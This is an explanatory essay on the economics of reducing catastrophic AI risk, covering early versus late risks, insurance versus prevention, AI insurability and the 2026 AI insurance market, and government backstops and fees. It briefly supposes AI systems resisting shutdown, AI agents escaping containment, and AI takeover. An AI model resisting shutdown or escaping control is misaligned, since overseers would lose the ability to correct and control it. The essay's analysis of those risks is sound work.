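Some measures work in several futures. Chin distinguishes measures that suit a whole type of risk, such as clearer accountability for unintended harm, from those that interrupt one route to catastrophe. With a broad measure, the funder doesn't have to guess which future will come, but the measure may remove less risk in each of them. As a cheaper way to prepare, Dung and Mai suggest developing some safety techniques and keeping them in reserve. If AI systems began to resist being shut down, for example, developers could switch to a training method that makes such resistance less likely.

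Concentrating funding on one measure is right when the amount is too small to change the returns. A donor with $1 million can usually give all of it to the best measure, because the last dollar will do almost as much good as the first. They should still look at what everyone else funds, since the world's combination of measures matters, not their own. Concentrating is also right when a measure has to pass a threshold before it works at all.

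### Early risks and late ones

A funder also has to divide effort between dangers that might arrive soon and those that might arrive decades from now. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that early dangers can deserve more work even if they are less likely than later ones. Only people alive now can prepare for an early danger, while future people can also work on a later one. With diminishing returns, extra work achieves more on a danger that will receive little work in total.

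He compared two cases: human-level AI arriving within 20 years, and arriving 20 to 70 years from now. If extra work today does not affect how much others do later, the comparison is:

**value of early work ÷ value of late work = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × (total work on the late problem ÷ total work on the early one)**

Relevance is how useful today's work would be when the danger arrives, and it tends to be higher for nearer dangers. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which implied that work on early AI was about three times as valuable.

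His other model assumes that work attracts more work. If a new researcher inspires others, adding 1% to the work done so far keeps the total 1% higher permanently. Work on late dangers then has decades to grow, and the value of adding to it depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much, so work on it was about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models and concluded that work on both problems was of similar value, with a weak case for shifting towards the early one.

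The argument is probably stronger now. The AI Impacts survey's median date for machines that outdo people at every task is 2042, less than 20 years away. If the early and late cases are equally likely and the other estimates stay the same, both models favor early work, one by a factor of 15 and the other by a factor of 3. But the other estimates have surely changed as the field has grown, and they were never firm. The five researchers who compared the total work on the two problems gave ratios from 1.4 to 30.

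The two models also imply different kinds of work. Funding for an early danger should go to safeguards that developers can use within a few years, while funding for a late one can go to training researchers and building institutions. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* similarly argues that if climate change does great harm within a decade, the cause will probably be an unforeseen feedback rather than the slow build-up of emissions, so the useful preparations differ too.

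Cotton-Barratt suspected that people neglect early dangers partly out of embarrassment. Someone who prepares for an event with a 1% chance will look foolish 99% of the time, and few people want to spend 20 years on work that will probably seem wasted. A funder can reduce this problem by recording in advance the probability that justified the work, so that others can judge the decision by what people knew at the time.

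## How far safety spending resembles an insurance premium

People who want more spending on AI safety often compare it to insuring a house. Suppose a $300,000 house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down each year. The expected loss is $300 a year, but many owners would pay a premium of $450. An AI catastrophe would be a far greater loss than a house fire, so by the same logic society should pay more than the expected loss to avoid one.

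The premise about houses is true of anyone averse to risk, because the owner can easily spare the $450 premium but would badly need the $300,000 after losing their home. The premise about the size of an AI catastrophe is also true. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because risk aversion affects how much people will pay for insurance differently from how much they will pay for prevention. Insurance pays the owner after a fire, while safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

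### Insurance, stockpiles and prevention

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished three ways to deal with a possible loss. Market insurance moves money from good outcomes to bad ones. Self-insurance makes the loss smaller, and self-protection makes it less likely. *Prevention and precaution*, a survey of later research by Courbage, Rey and Treich, gives sprinklers as an example of self-insurance and stronger locks as an example of self-protection. Good brakes are both, because they prevent some crashes and make others less severe.

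A fund that compensates the victims of an AI disaster works like market insurance. So do the industry mutuals and catastrophe bonds that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests for the largest AI losses. Companies in a mutual cover one another, and investors in a catastrophe bond lose money if the disaster happens. Food stockpiles and spare power capacity are self-insurance, while safety research is self-protection.

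Market insurance can discourage self-protection, since an owner with full cover has less to lose from a fire. But Ehrlich and Becker found that it can also encourage self-protection if the insurer charges careful customers less.

*National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies the distinction to whole countries, which usually can't buy market insurance. In its example, an island floods every other year unless it builds dikes. Six-foot dikes reduce this to one year in six, and 15-foot dikes to one year in 11. The island can also store food in dry years. To have 100 tonnes for each flood, it has to set aside 100 tonnes every dry year without dikes, 20 with the lower dikes and 10 with the higher ones.

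Prevention therefore makes preparation cheaper, and a government may miss this if separate agencies handle the two. If the food agency makes flood years as comfortable as dry ones, a dike agency that looks only at the harm from floods will see nothing left to prevent. In Ihori and McGuire's model, the dike agency builds no dikes if stockpiling is available at a price that matches the odds of a flood. Real agencies would probably still build some, because no stockpile covers every loss. But a government could easily spend too little on preventing AI catastrophes for the same reason if one ministry prepared for emergencies and another regulated developers.

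### Why more caution does not always mean more prevention

*Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (Dionne and Eeckhoudt, 1984) showed that more risk-averse people spend more on self-insurance but not necessarily on self-protection. Self-insurance, such as a stockpile, costs money in good times and helps in the worst ones. Self-protection, or prevention, makes the good times more likely, but if the catastrophe happens anyway, it leaves people with less money to face it.

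Suppose a society has 100 units of wealth and faces a 2% chance of a catastrophe that would destroy 90 of them. A stockpile would halve the loss to 45, and research would halve the probability to 1%. Each lowers the expected loss by 0.9 units. The most that the society would pay for the research is the amount d that leaves it exactly as well off on average as before:

**1% × u(10 − d) + 99% × u(100 − d) = 2% × u(10) + 98% × u(100)**

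Here u(w) is the welfare people get from wealth w. With a risk aversion of 2, for example, u(w) is −1 ÷ w and d is 3.5. A risk aversion of 0 means people care only about the average.

| Risk aversion | Most the society would pay for the stockpile | Most it would pay for the research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 13.4 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 44.1 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 45.0 | 0.7 |

The value of the stockpile keeps rising with risk aversion, as the premium argument predicts, but the value of the research rises and then falls. At a risk aversion of 10, the society cares about little except the worst outcome, where spending on research would leave it with less than the 10 units it would otherwise have. It would therefore pay less for the research than the 0.9 units the research saves on average. Few economists would use a value as high as 10, but the amount the society would pay already falls as risk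 aversion rises from 2 to 4, the two values in Martin and Pindyck's list of seven dangers.

The premium argument works better for smaller losses. If the catastrophe destroyed 20 units instead of 90, the most the society would pay for the research would increase with each row of the table, from 0.2 to 0.25, 0.31 and 0.64.

Caution is also more likely to increase prevention when the probability of loss is low. For one simple form of u, Dionne and Eeckhoudt found that it does so whenever that probability is below one half. But Courbage and colleagues explain that later work showed the threshold depends on people's preferences. Peter (2025), in *The Self-Protection Problem*, calls clean results in this field "notoriously difficult" to derive. The 2% probability in the example is not low enough to guarantee that more caution means more research.

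The timing of the spending also matters. The table assumes that the research money comes out of the wealth people would fall back on in a catastrophe. Courbage and colleagues describe a model by the economist Menegatti in which people pay for prevention in an earlier period. Some people who would spend less than a risk-neutral person in the usual model spend more in this one. Suppose the society in the example pays for the research out of an earlier year's income of 100, which people would otherwise have spent before the danger arrived. The most it would pay now rises from 0.9 to 8.3, 55 and 83.

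The premium argument is probably stronger than it appears from the table, because governments usually pay for research long before they need the results. It would be weaker if they paid for the research by depleting emergency reserves.

The result for stockpiles depends on their reliability. If the stored food might spoil, the worst outcome is a catastrophe in which people have lost both the food and the money they spent on it. A very cautious society might then stockpile less.

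### When nobody is left to be paid

Market insurance against extinction is worthless because nobody would be alive to receive the payment. A stockpile is also worthless against extinction unless it keeps some people alive. If it does, it makes extinction less likely, so it counts as self-protection against extinction even though it is self-insurance against the wider disaster. The case for spending money to avoid extinction must therefore rest on self-protection. Jones's argument for spending at least 1% of US GDP (more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford GSB, 2026) already does, because it is based on the value of reducing the probability of death and involves no payout.

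People also decline to insure some losses they would survive. Cook and Graham (1977), in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, point out that a household would not want life insurance on a dependent child. Money can't replace the child, and the parents have more use for it while the child is alive. Yet most parents would pay a lot to keep their child safe.

Cook and Graham show that this is true of irreplaceable things in general, as long as people value them more when they are richer. The amount of insurance people would buy, even at a price equal to the expected loss, understates what protection is worth to them. So if people don't want insurance against extinction, that doesn't show that they value survival little.

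Extinction also removes the drawback of prevention in the earlier example, because nobody would be left to use the unspent money. But greater risk aversion does not always make people willing to pay more to reduce the risk. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt, in *Does risk aversion increase the value of mortality risk*, found that the effect depends on which other features of people's preferences stay the same.

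Suppose that people with different levels of risk aversion all value small reductions in the risk of extinction at the same rate, and that at this rate a larger reduction would be worth half a year's consumption. Someone with a risk aversion of 0 would give up 50% of a year's consumption for it. Someone with a risk aversion of 2 would give up 33%, and someone with a risk aversion of 4 only 26%, because each further sacrifice hurts them more. Growiec and Prettner reached the opposite result because they instead held fixed the level of consumption at which life has no value. In their model, greater risk aversion raises the value of life.

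Because nobody could be compensated after extinction, a proposal called apocalypse insurance would make AI developers pay people in advance for putting their lives at risk. At $10 million per life, a developer would owe Americans $330 billion for each 0.01 percentage point of extinction risk it added. In the online discussion *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, a critic points out that a developer planning to keep 10% of the universe for itself could avoid paying by offering humanity an extra 1% and arguing that this is worth far more than the money.

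Despite its name, the scheme is closer to a tax on risk than to insurance. It would give developers a strong reason to invest in self-protection, but it would not reduce anyone's losses if a catastrophe happened.

### What survives of the comparison

Home insurance can be worth buying even if the house never burns down. Safety spending can likewise be worthwhile even if the catastrophe would probably not have happened without it, so people should judge it by the odds at the time of the decision. Suppose a measure lowers the risk of a catastrophe over a decade from 2% to 1.9%. The chance of a safe decade rises from 98% to 98.1%, so a safe decade is almost no evidence that the measure worked. A catastrophe would also be weak evidence against the measure, because it was nearly as likely to happen with the measure as without it.

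The insurance comparison is less helpful for checking the odds, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes. Even a useless measure would be followed by a safe decade 98% of the time, so funders need to examine the original estimate more carefully than a homeowner examines a premium.

A lack of insurance can be a reason to pay more than the expected loss for prevention. Cook and Graham cite an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in which a community has one fire a year that does $10,000 of damage. Without insurance, the community is willing to pay $12,000 a year to rent an engine that prevents the fire. If residents could share the cost of each fire through an insurance pool, the engine would be worth only $10,000 to them. Humanity has no outsiders to share the losses from a global catastrophe, so an extra payment like the community's $2,000 can make sense for a catastrophe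 that people would survive, subject to the limits described above.

Countries can still pool some AI risks. If a cyberattack cut off one country's electricity, for example, others could send money and equipment. They cannot pool a loss that hits all of them at once, but they can share the cost of preventing it. Suppose a $2 billion research programme would lower the world's expected loss by $20 billion, spread evenly over 20 countries. Each country would gain $1 billion, so none would fund the programme alone, but all would benefit if each paid $100 million.

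Every country would still prefer the others to pay. In Ihori and McGuire's model of two countries, one may provide all the prevention and stockpiles, and it is then no better off than it would be on its own. Both gain if one provides the prevention and the other the stockpiles.

### Hedging with AI shares

Investors can also buy assets that should rise in value if AI makes them poorer. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) considers a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving the household with 25% less. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, and their dividends more than triple. AI shares therefore pay most when the household needs money most. They are only a partial hedge, because the household cannot buy founders' private stakes or shares in companies that do not yet exist.

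If such a jump has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares in the model cost 26.5 times their annual dividends and other shares 13.3 times. If one in five jumps would cause extinction, these figures fall to 20.5 and 12. AI shares are then worth less as a hedge because they pay nothing if everyone is dead. They would also fail as a hedge in a collapse that people survived if the companies were gone, markets had closed or no court could enforce a shareholder's claim. Winnings from a bet on catastrophe would be hard to collect for the same reasons.

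The model also covers government transfers, which would act like a national compensation fund. In its most extreme case, total consumption grows tenfold but the household's share falls to a twentieth of what it was, so its consumption halves. If the government taxed the AI owners' consumption at 30% and wasted 27% of the revenue, the household would still have 3.5 times its original consumption. But this requires the government to still be able to tax the AI owners.

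These numbers illustrate how a hedge might work and are not forecasts. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and Chen warns in the preface that one proposition is incorrect as written. The proposition is that people who can't hedge may rationally block AI development even when the total gains exceed the losses. Chen says it holds if the model leaves out the risk of extinction.

Buying AI shares does not reduce the chance of a catastrophe. It could slightly increase that chance, because higher share prices make it cheaper for AI companies to raise money and expand.

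## What insurers can price and what they leave uncovered

Insurers have a financial reason to find out which safeguards work, because they pay the claims when one fails. If insurers lowered an AI company's premium whenever it adopted a good safeguard, the company could judge each safeguard by how much it reduced the premium, rather than by guesswork, as funders do. But this only works for losses that insurers are willing to cover, and at present they knowingly cover very little of the risk from AI.

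### What makes a risk insurable

A risk is easiest to insure when the insurer has records of past losses, losses strike policyholders independently, the amount the insurer could owe is limited, and the law is clear about who must pay. House fires meet these conditions well, but AI risks meet them badly, especially for the largest losses.

Martin Eling, an insurance economist, used four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits for his 2026 study *Understanding AI risk*. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, recorded cases grew by between 29.7% and 62.2% a year, depending on the database. Eling warns against treating these figures as estimates of losses, because they also reflect wider use of AI and changes in reporting. The records also go out of date quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that the length of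 the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so last year's claims may be a poor guide to next year's systems.

Claims also vary widely in size. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, lists losses from 812 Canadian dollars, over a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The range is wide partly because it combines very different risks, which insurers could cover in separate policies.

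Independence between losses matters because an insurer pays a few policyholders' claims out of everyone's premiums. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects $10 million in claims a year, and $20 million would be enough in more than 99.8% of years. If all the companies depend on one AI model and have their losses at the same time, the expected claims are still $10 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. The second case is a concern because, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three providers supply the models for over 80% of deployments.

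The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry think tank, tested generative AI against nine standard criteria of insurability. According to Allen, it failed three. The maximum loss is too large, the average loss is too unpredictable, and insurers know much less than their customers about how those customers use AI. As a result, the companies with the riskiest systems are the most eager to buy cover, and a company may become careless once it is insured.

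Liability is also unclear. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, which leaves most of the risk with the customer. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability law in 2025. *The insurability of AI-related risks* (2025) finds that the EU's recent legislation could make some losses harder for insurers to foresee by adding legal uncertainties.

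Eling concludes that insurers can manage some AI risks, such as operational errors with a clear cause and a limited cost. He considers it much harder to insure failures that hit many organisations at once, losses with no clear culprit, and extreme scenarios with little historical data. Tail risk falls mostly into this harder group.

### The market in autumn 2026

In January 2026, US insurers gained a standard way to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury and damage. The Insurance Services Office, which writes policy wording that many insurers use, published the optional exclusions and is considering more for AI agents. Insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026, according to a count cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

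That number overstates how far insurers have withdrawn from covering AI, because an insurer that files an exclusion does not have to use it. AIG, for example, told reporters that it adopts the standard forms automatically. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited and argues that policyholders should worry more about older exclusions, such as those for cyber losses, which can also apply to AI claims.

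Most cover for AI is "silent", meaning that an ordinary policy neither includes nor excludes AI losses. The broker Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in this category, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Hindustan Times. A company with silent cover may learn only after a disaster whether its insurer will pay. The insurer also has not charged for the risk, so the premium gives the company no reason to be careful.

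AI-specific policies are small. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, and a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has the same limit. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI lawsuits*, based on a 2025 Financial Times report, put OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at about $300 million. The head of one specialist insurer told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells it.

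Anthropic made a similar point in the documents it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public (IT Masters Mag, *IPO de Anthropic*). It warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also says that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (National Law Review, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Companies list every conceivable danger in these documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. The filing is better evidence about the supply of insurance, because Anthropic has tried to buy some and brokers describe the same shortage.

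### How premiums could reward safeguards

An insurer can reward a safeguard by charging less to companies that use it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that insurers without long claims records price cover partly on how an AI system performs in realistic tests. Munich Re already does something similar. It agrees on a target error rate with the customer and pays if the system does worse.

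Insurers can also refuse to cover companies that fail an audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company requires customers to meet its own safety standard for AI agents, and outside testers check them every quarter. Insurers have a stronger incentive than auditors to judge risks correctly, because they have to pay the claim if they are wrong, while auditors usually lose only some reputation.

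Insurers have also funded safety research. They founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to study the fire hazards of electrical equipment, and later paid for car crash tests. The Institute for Law & AI says this work contributed to a 90% fall in road deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Better roads and medicine must have contributed too, so the insurers' share is hard to know.

It is harder to reward a safeguard against a catastrophe, because an insurer only cares about losses up to the policy limit:

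**expected claims = sum over outcomes of probability × (loss or policy limit, whichever is smaller)**

Suppose a developer has a policy with a $50 million limit and can choose between two safeguards. (The numbers are invented.)

| Safeguard | Effect | Fall in expected loss per year | Fall in expected claims per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 10% to 5% | $5 million | $2.5 million |
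| Y | cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1% | $1 billion | $50,000 |

Y prevents 200 times as much harm on average, but X saves the insurer 50 times as much money. A developer guided by its premium would buy X and ignore Y. The insurer would save more from Y than from X only if the policy limit were above $5 billion, about 100 times the largest limits available for AI.

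### When insurance reduces harm

People have long disagreed about whether insurance makes companies more careful overall. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's checks and prices more than make up for the carelessness that cover encourages. This is most likely if the company was taking too little care to begin with.

Trout finds several reasons why AI developers might take too little care. They are racing for market share, their founders may be overconfident, and much of the benefit of one company's safety research goes to its rivals. A company may also be "judgment-proof", meaning it could cause more harm than it could pay for. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets could prevent a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by spending $100 million. The safeguard is worth $1 billion to the public but only $50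 million to the developer, which can't lose more than it has, so the developer doesn't buy it.

Compulsory insurance would help, but a modest amount would not make the safeguard profitable for the developer. If the developer had to hold $20 billion of cover, a well-informed insurer would lower its premium by about $20 million for the safeguard. The developer would then gain a total of $70 million from a safeguard that costs $100 million. It would need $50 billion of cover to break even, which is probably more than private insurers could provide.

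The analysis suggests that insurance does most to reduce harm in large accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers, because bystanders can't respond to an injury by leaving the company, as customers can. Trout therefore recommends a narrow requirement that the few leading developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single mutual. They could not meet this requirement with a captive, an insurer that one company owns to cover itself. Allen reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored captives, but a company that insures itself has no outsider with money at stake checking its safeguards.

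A single mutual would also have a stronger reason to pay for research. Suppose a $30 million project would lower expected claims by $10 million at each of five developers. An insurer that covered only one of them would lose money by funding the project, but a mutual that covered all five would reduce its expected claims by $50 million.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a requirement to buy insurance, though the company did not fund the article. The proposal also suits accidents better than misuse, because criminals don't pay the developer's premium. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* acknowledges that insurers will always struggle to price or control what criminals do.

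### Insurers that wait, exclude or underprice

The main evidence against relying on insurers comes from cyber insurance. Allen describes a 2025 study by legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who conclude that cyber insurers largely failed to improve security. The insurers competed by offering lower prices and broader cover, asked only shallow questions about security, and enforced their requirements inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed customers who paid ransoms to hackers, which may have helped finance more attacks.

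Insurers are especially tempted to underprice rare disasters. An insurer that takes on a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion claim should charge at least $10 million a year. If it charges $2 million, it still has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. During that time it will look better run than a competitor that charged the right price and lost its customers.

Insurers may also wait for AI to cause losses before they price the risk. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to grow from a niche product into a mainstream one, and insurers learned to price it mostly from a series of large breaches between 2013 and 2017. Waiting for losses is a reasonable way to learn about small risks, such as chatbots that invent refund policies, but not about catastrophes.

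Two other insurance scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, are more optimistic. They argued in May 2026 that worries about the insurability of AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", since ordinary policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will develop. They may well be right about everyday losses, but insurers that can handle $10 million claims might still be unable to cover a $100 billion loss.

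### The nuclear model

The US government faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover nuclear power stations without government backing. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divides the cost of an accident into layers. The operator's private insurance pays first. If that runs out, all nuclear operators contribute to a second layer after the accident. The federal government is the backstop if both layers run out.

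According to Allen, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* sketches a version for AI, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If the pool were $20 billion, the layers would divide a $100 billion catastrophe like this:

| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| The developer's private insurance | $0.5 billion |
| All the large developers together | $20 billion |
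| The government | $79.5 billion |

The shared layer gives each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety. But nuclear operators can spread their layer across roughly 100 reactors, while five AI developers would owe $4 billion each. They would also have to raise the money just after an AI catastrophe, when their own share prices might have collapsed, so it would be safer to collect contributions in advance.

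Officials must also be able to tell when the government layer applies. Nuclear reactors are at known sites, but a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. Allen points to a $1.4 billion dispute over whether a 2017 cyberattack counted as an act of war, which the parties settled only in 2024.

The government's layer of coverage does little to encourage safety unless developers' fees depend on the risk they pose. The US government based the fees for its nuclear guarantee on each plant's maximum power output (Trout 2024, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*), so operators could not lower their fees by running their plants more safely.

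### Trout's risk-based government fee

In the 2024 paper, Trout proposes a government scheme that would charge developers a risk-based fee for each training run above a certain amount of computing power. A government agency would estimate the harm from various disasters, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probabilities. If the experts put the chance of a $10 trillion disaster at 0.01%, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $1 billion.

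Because developers have an obvious reason to understate the danger, Trout would exclude a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. Trout would also pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. For example, if 30% of experts put the risk above 1%, but experts on average expected only 15% to say so, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. In theory, people do best by answering honestly, as long as they expect most others to be honest too.

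The method can reveal what experts believe, but those beliefs may be wrong. Their estimates differ so widely that the fee in the example could as easily be $10 billion. Still, developers could use the scheme to see which risks they need to reduce to lower their fees, and it doesn't depend on a disaster happening first.

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research that developers choose together. The paper recommends that the government match developers' contributions through quadratic financing, which sets a project's total funding at the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million, but if one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. The method favours research that many developers find useful, although they could cheat by secretly agreeing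 to fund one another's projects.

The scheme is a form of insurance for catastrophes that people survive, because the government would compensate the victims, but for extinction it is only a tax on risk, as apocalypse insurance would be.

### Weil's punitive damages

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed using the courts instead. As Trout describes the idea, when a developer is sued over a smaller harm and its conduct also risked a disaster too large for anyone to pay for, the court would add punitive damages. The developer would then pay for the uninsurable risk while it still had the money.

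Suppose a developer releases a system that has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $100 million. Courts can collect this amount only if the smaller accident happens. Because that has a 10% chance, they would have to award $1 billion in punitive damages on top of the $10 million. A developer expecting such awards would have a reason to reduce the risk, and any insurer that covered them would have to price them into its premium.

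Trout objects that this would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. Courts would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe case by case, and developers might find it cheaper to hire better lawyers than to improve safety. Some catastrophes may also have no smaller accidents that resemble them.

Developers might also prevent the small accident without making the catastrophe less likely. In the example, a developer could avoid the $1 billion award by fixing only the fault behind the $10 million accident. The proposal works best if the same safeguard prevents both the small accident and the catastrophe. Better containment of AI agents might do this, since an agent that escapes a test and one that escapes permanently probably exploit similar weaknesses.

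### The $100 billion scenario

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, describes a hypothetical AI disaster that causes about $100 billion of direct damage. If insurers then withdrew cover, businesses stopped adopting AI and investors pulled out, the United States could lose several trillion dollars of GDP over five years. Such a withdrawal of cover has some precedent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers abruptly stopped covering terrorism, which halted large construction projects and grounded airlines until the government stepped in.

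The figure is an illustration, with no estimate of how likely such a disaster is, but it shows how much of the harm could fall outside insurance. Lowering the chance of the disaster by one basis point would avoid $10 million of direct damage on average. If the slowdown cost $3 trillion, the same reduction would avoid another $300 million, almost none of which would appear in insurance claims.

The report has 37 authors, including researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers, but the lead author and some others work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The company sells the kind of cover that the report says the economy needs, which is a reason for caution about the report's more hopeful claims. Two of these are that businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 and that good insurance would add about $200 billion to US GDP over a decade. The company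 reached the GDP figure by adjusting one input in an International Monetary Fund forecast, without access to the full model.

The authors are more persuasive about the limits of insurance. They expect catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, and consider larger ones almost uninsurable without government help. But admitting this may partly serve their interests, because insurers can more safely sell coverage up to a limit if a government covers losses above it.

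Catastrophe bonds could expand private insurance capacity somewhat. Suppose a mutual of AI developers sold $1 billion of bonds and held the money in a trust. Investors would receive interest plus a premium each year, and the mutual would use their money to pay claims if a defined AI disaster occurred. Raising the money in advance avoids the main weakness of collecting contributions after a disaster. With a 1% yearly chance of disaster, investors would want a premium of more than $10 million a year, and probably much more, because an AI disaster could also crash the stock market and hurt their other investments. If the bonds traded publicly, their price would give a rough, constantly updated estimate of the risk.

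### Four proposals for the US government

Allen's paper, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies published in September, proposes four steps for the United States:

- a national database of AI incidents, with voluntary anonymous reports and compulsory ones for severe cases
- a group of state and federal officials to judge how broad AI exclusions should be
- a layered government backstop for catastrophic losses
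- licensed organisations to verify that AI systems meet safety standards

The database has the widest support. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers can regulate AI, also want the government to collect standard data on incidents. The database would mainly help insurers price common losses, but reports of near misses could also help researchers estimate how likely the early steps of a catastrophe are. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests another source of information, modelled on the US terrorism insurance programme, which collects data from insurers every year in an exercise the article compares to war-gaming.

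Even if the government never had to pay, a free backstop would give developers less reason to be careful, so Allen's claim that an unused backstop would cost nothing is true only of cash payments. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the government would have to pay $80 billion, developers would be getting cover worth $80 million a year for nothing. Designing the backstop for AI would also take new legislation. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, argues that the terrorism programme does not suit even ordinary cyber losses, most of which are unrelated to terrorism, and calls for a separate federal programme for them.

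The fourth proposal needs the most scrutiny. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, paid for Allen's research. Connecticut has passed a law to test the idea from July 2027, and a bill in Ohio would go further by presuming that a verified developer is not liable for the harms its verification covers. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that the state would license the verifiers and could punish misconduct. State oversight would help, but a verifier that is too lenient still wouldn't have to pay for the damage. Under the Ohio bill the developer might not have to pay either, which would remove much of the pressure that makes insurance useful for safety.

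Allen's main aim is to speed up AI adoption. Cheaper insurance could do that without making any single system safer, in which case total risk would rise.

### Where coverage stops

| Size of loss | Who could pay today or with reforms |
|---|---|
| Up to about $50 million | an insurer, through a specialist AI policy |
| Up to about $300 million | several insurers together, as OpenAI has reportedly arranged |
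| Up to the low tens of billions | private insurers at full stretch, perhaps with mutuals and catastrophe bonds |
| Hundreds of billions or more | governments |
| Extinction | nobody |

Insurers, like judgment-proof developers, can't lose more than they have. If private insurers could pay at most $30 billion for AI losses, a $10 trillion catastrophe would cost them no more than a $30 billion one, so they have no reason to charge more to cover it. Even a perfectly informed insurer would therefore set a premium that reflects only a small part of the harm from the worst outcomes.

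The risk of some catastrophes would not raise the premium, because no court would remain that could order an insurer to pay. These include extinction, and could include a permanent dictatorship or a takeover by AI systems. Slower harms, such as a gradual loss of human influence over governments and markets, may have no single cause or liable party.

Insurance could still reduce these risks indirectly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that covering risks correlated with extinction may help control the risk of extinction itself. For example, an insurer that covered damage from escaped AI agents might insist on better monitoring, which could also help prevent a permanent loss of control. But no insurer would pay for a safeguard that matters only in the worst cases, such as a refuge for survivors or research on systems far more capable than today's. Governments and charities should probably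 consider these safeguards first, because companies save nothing on their premiums by paying for them.
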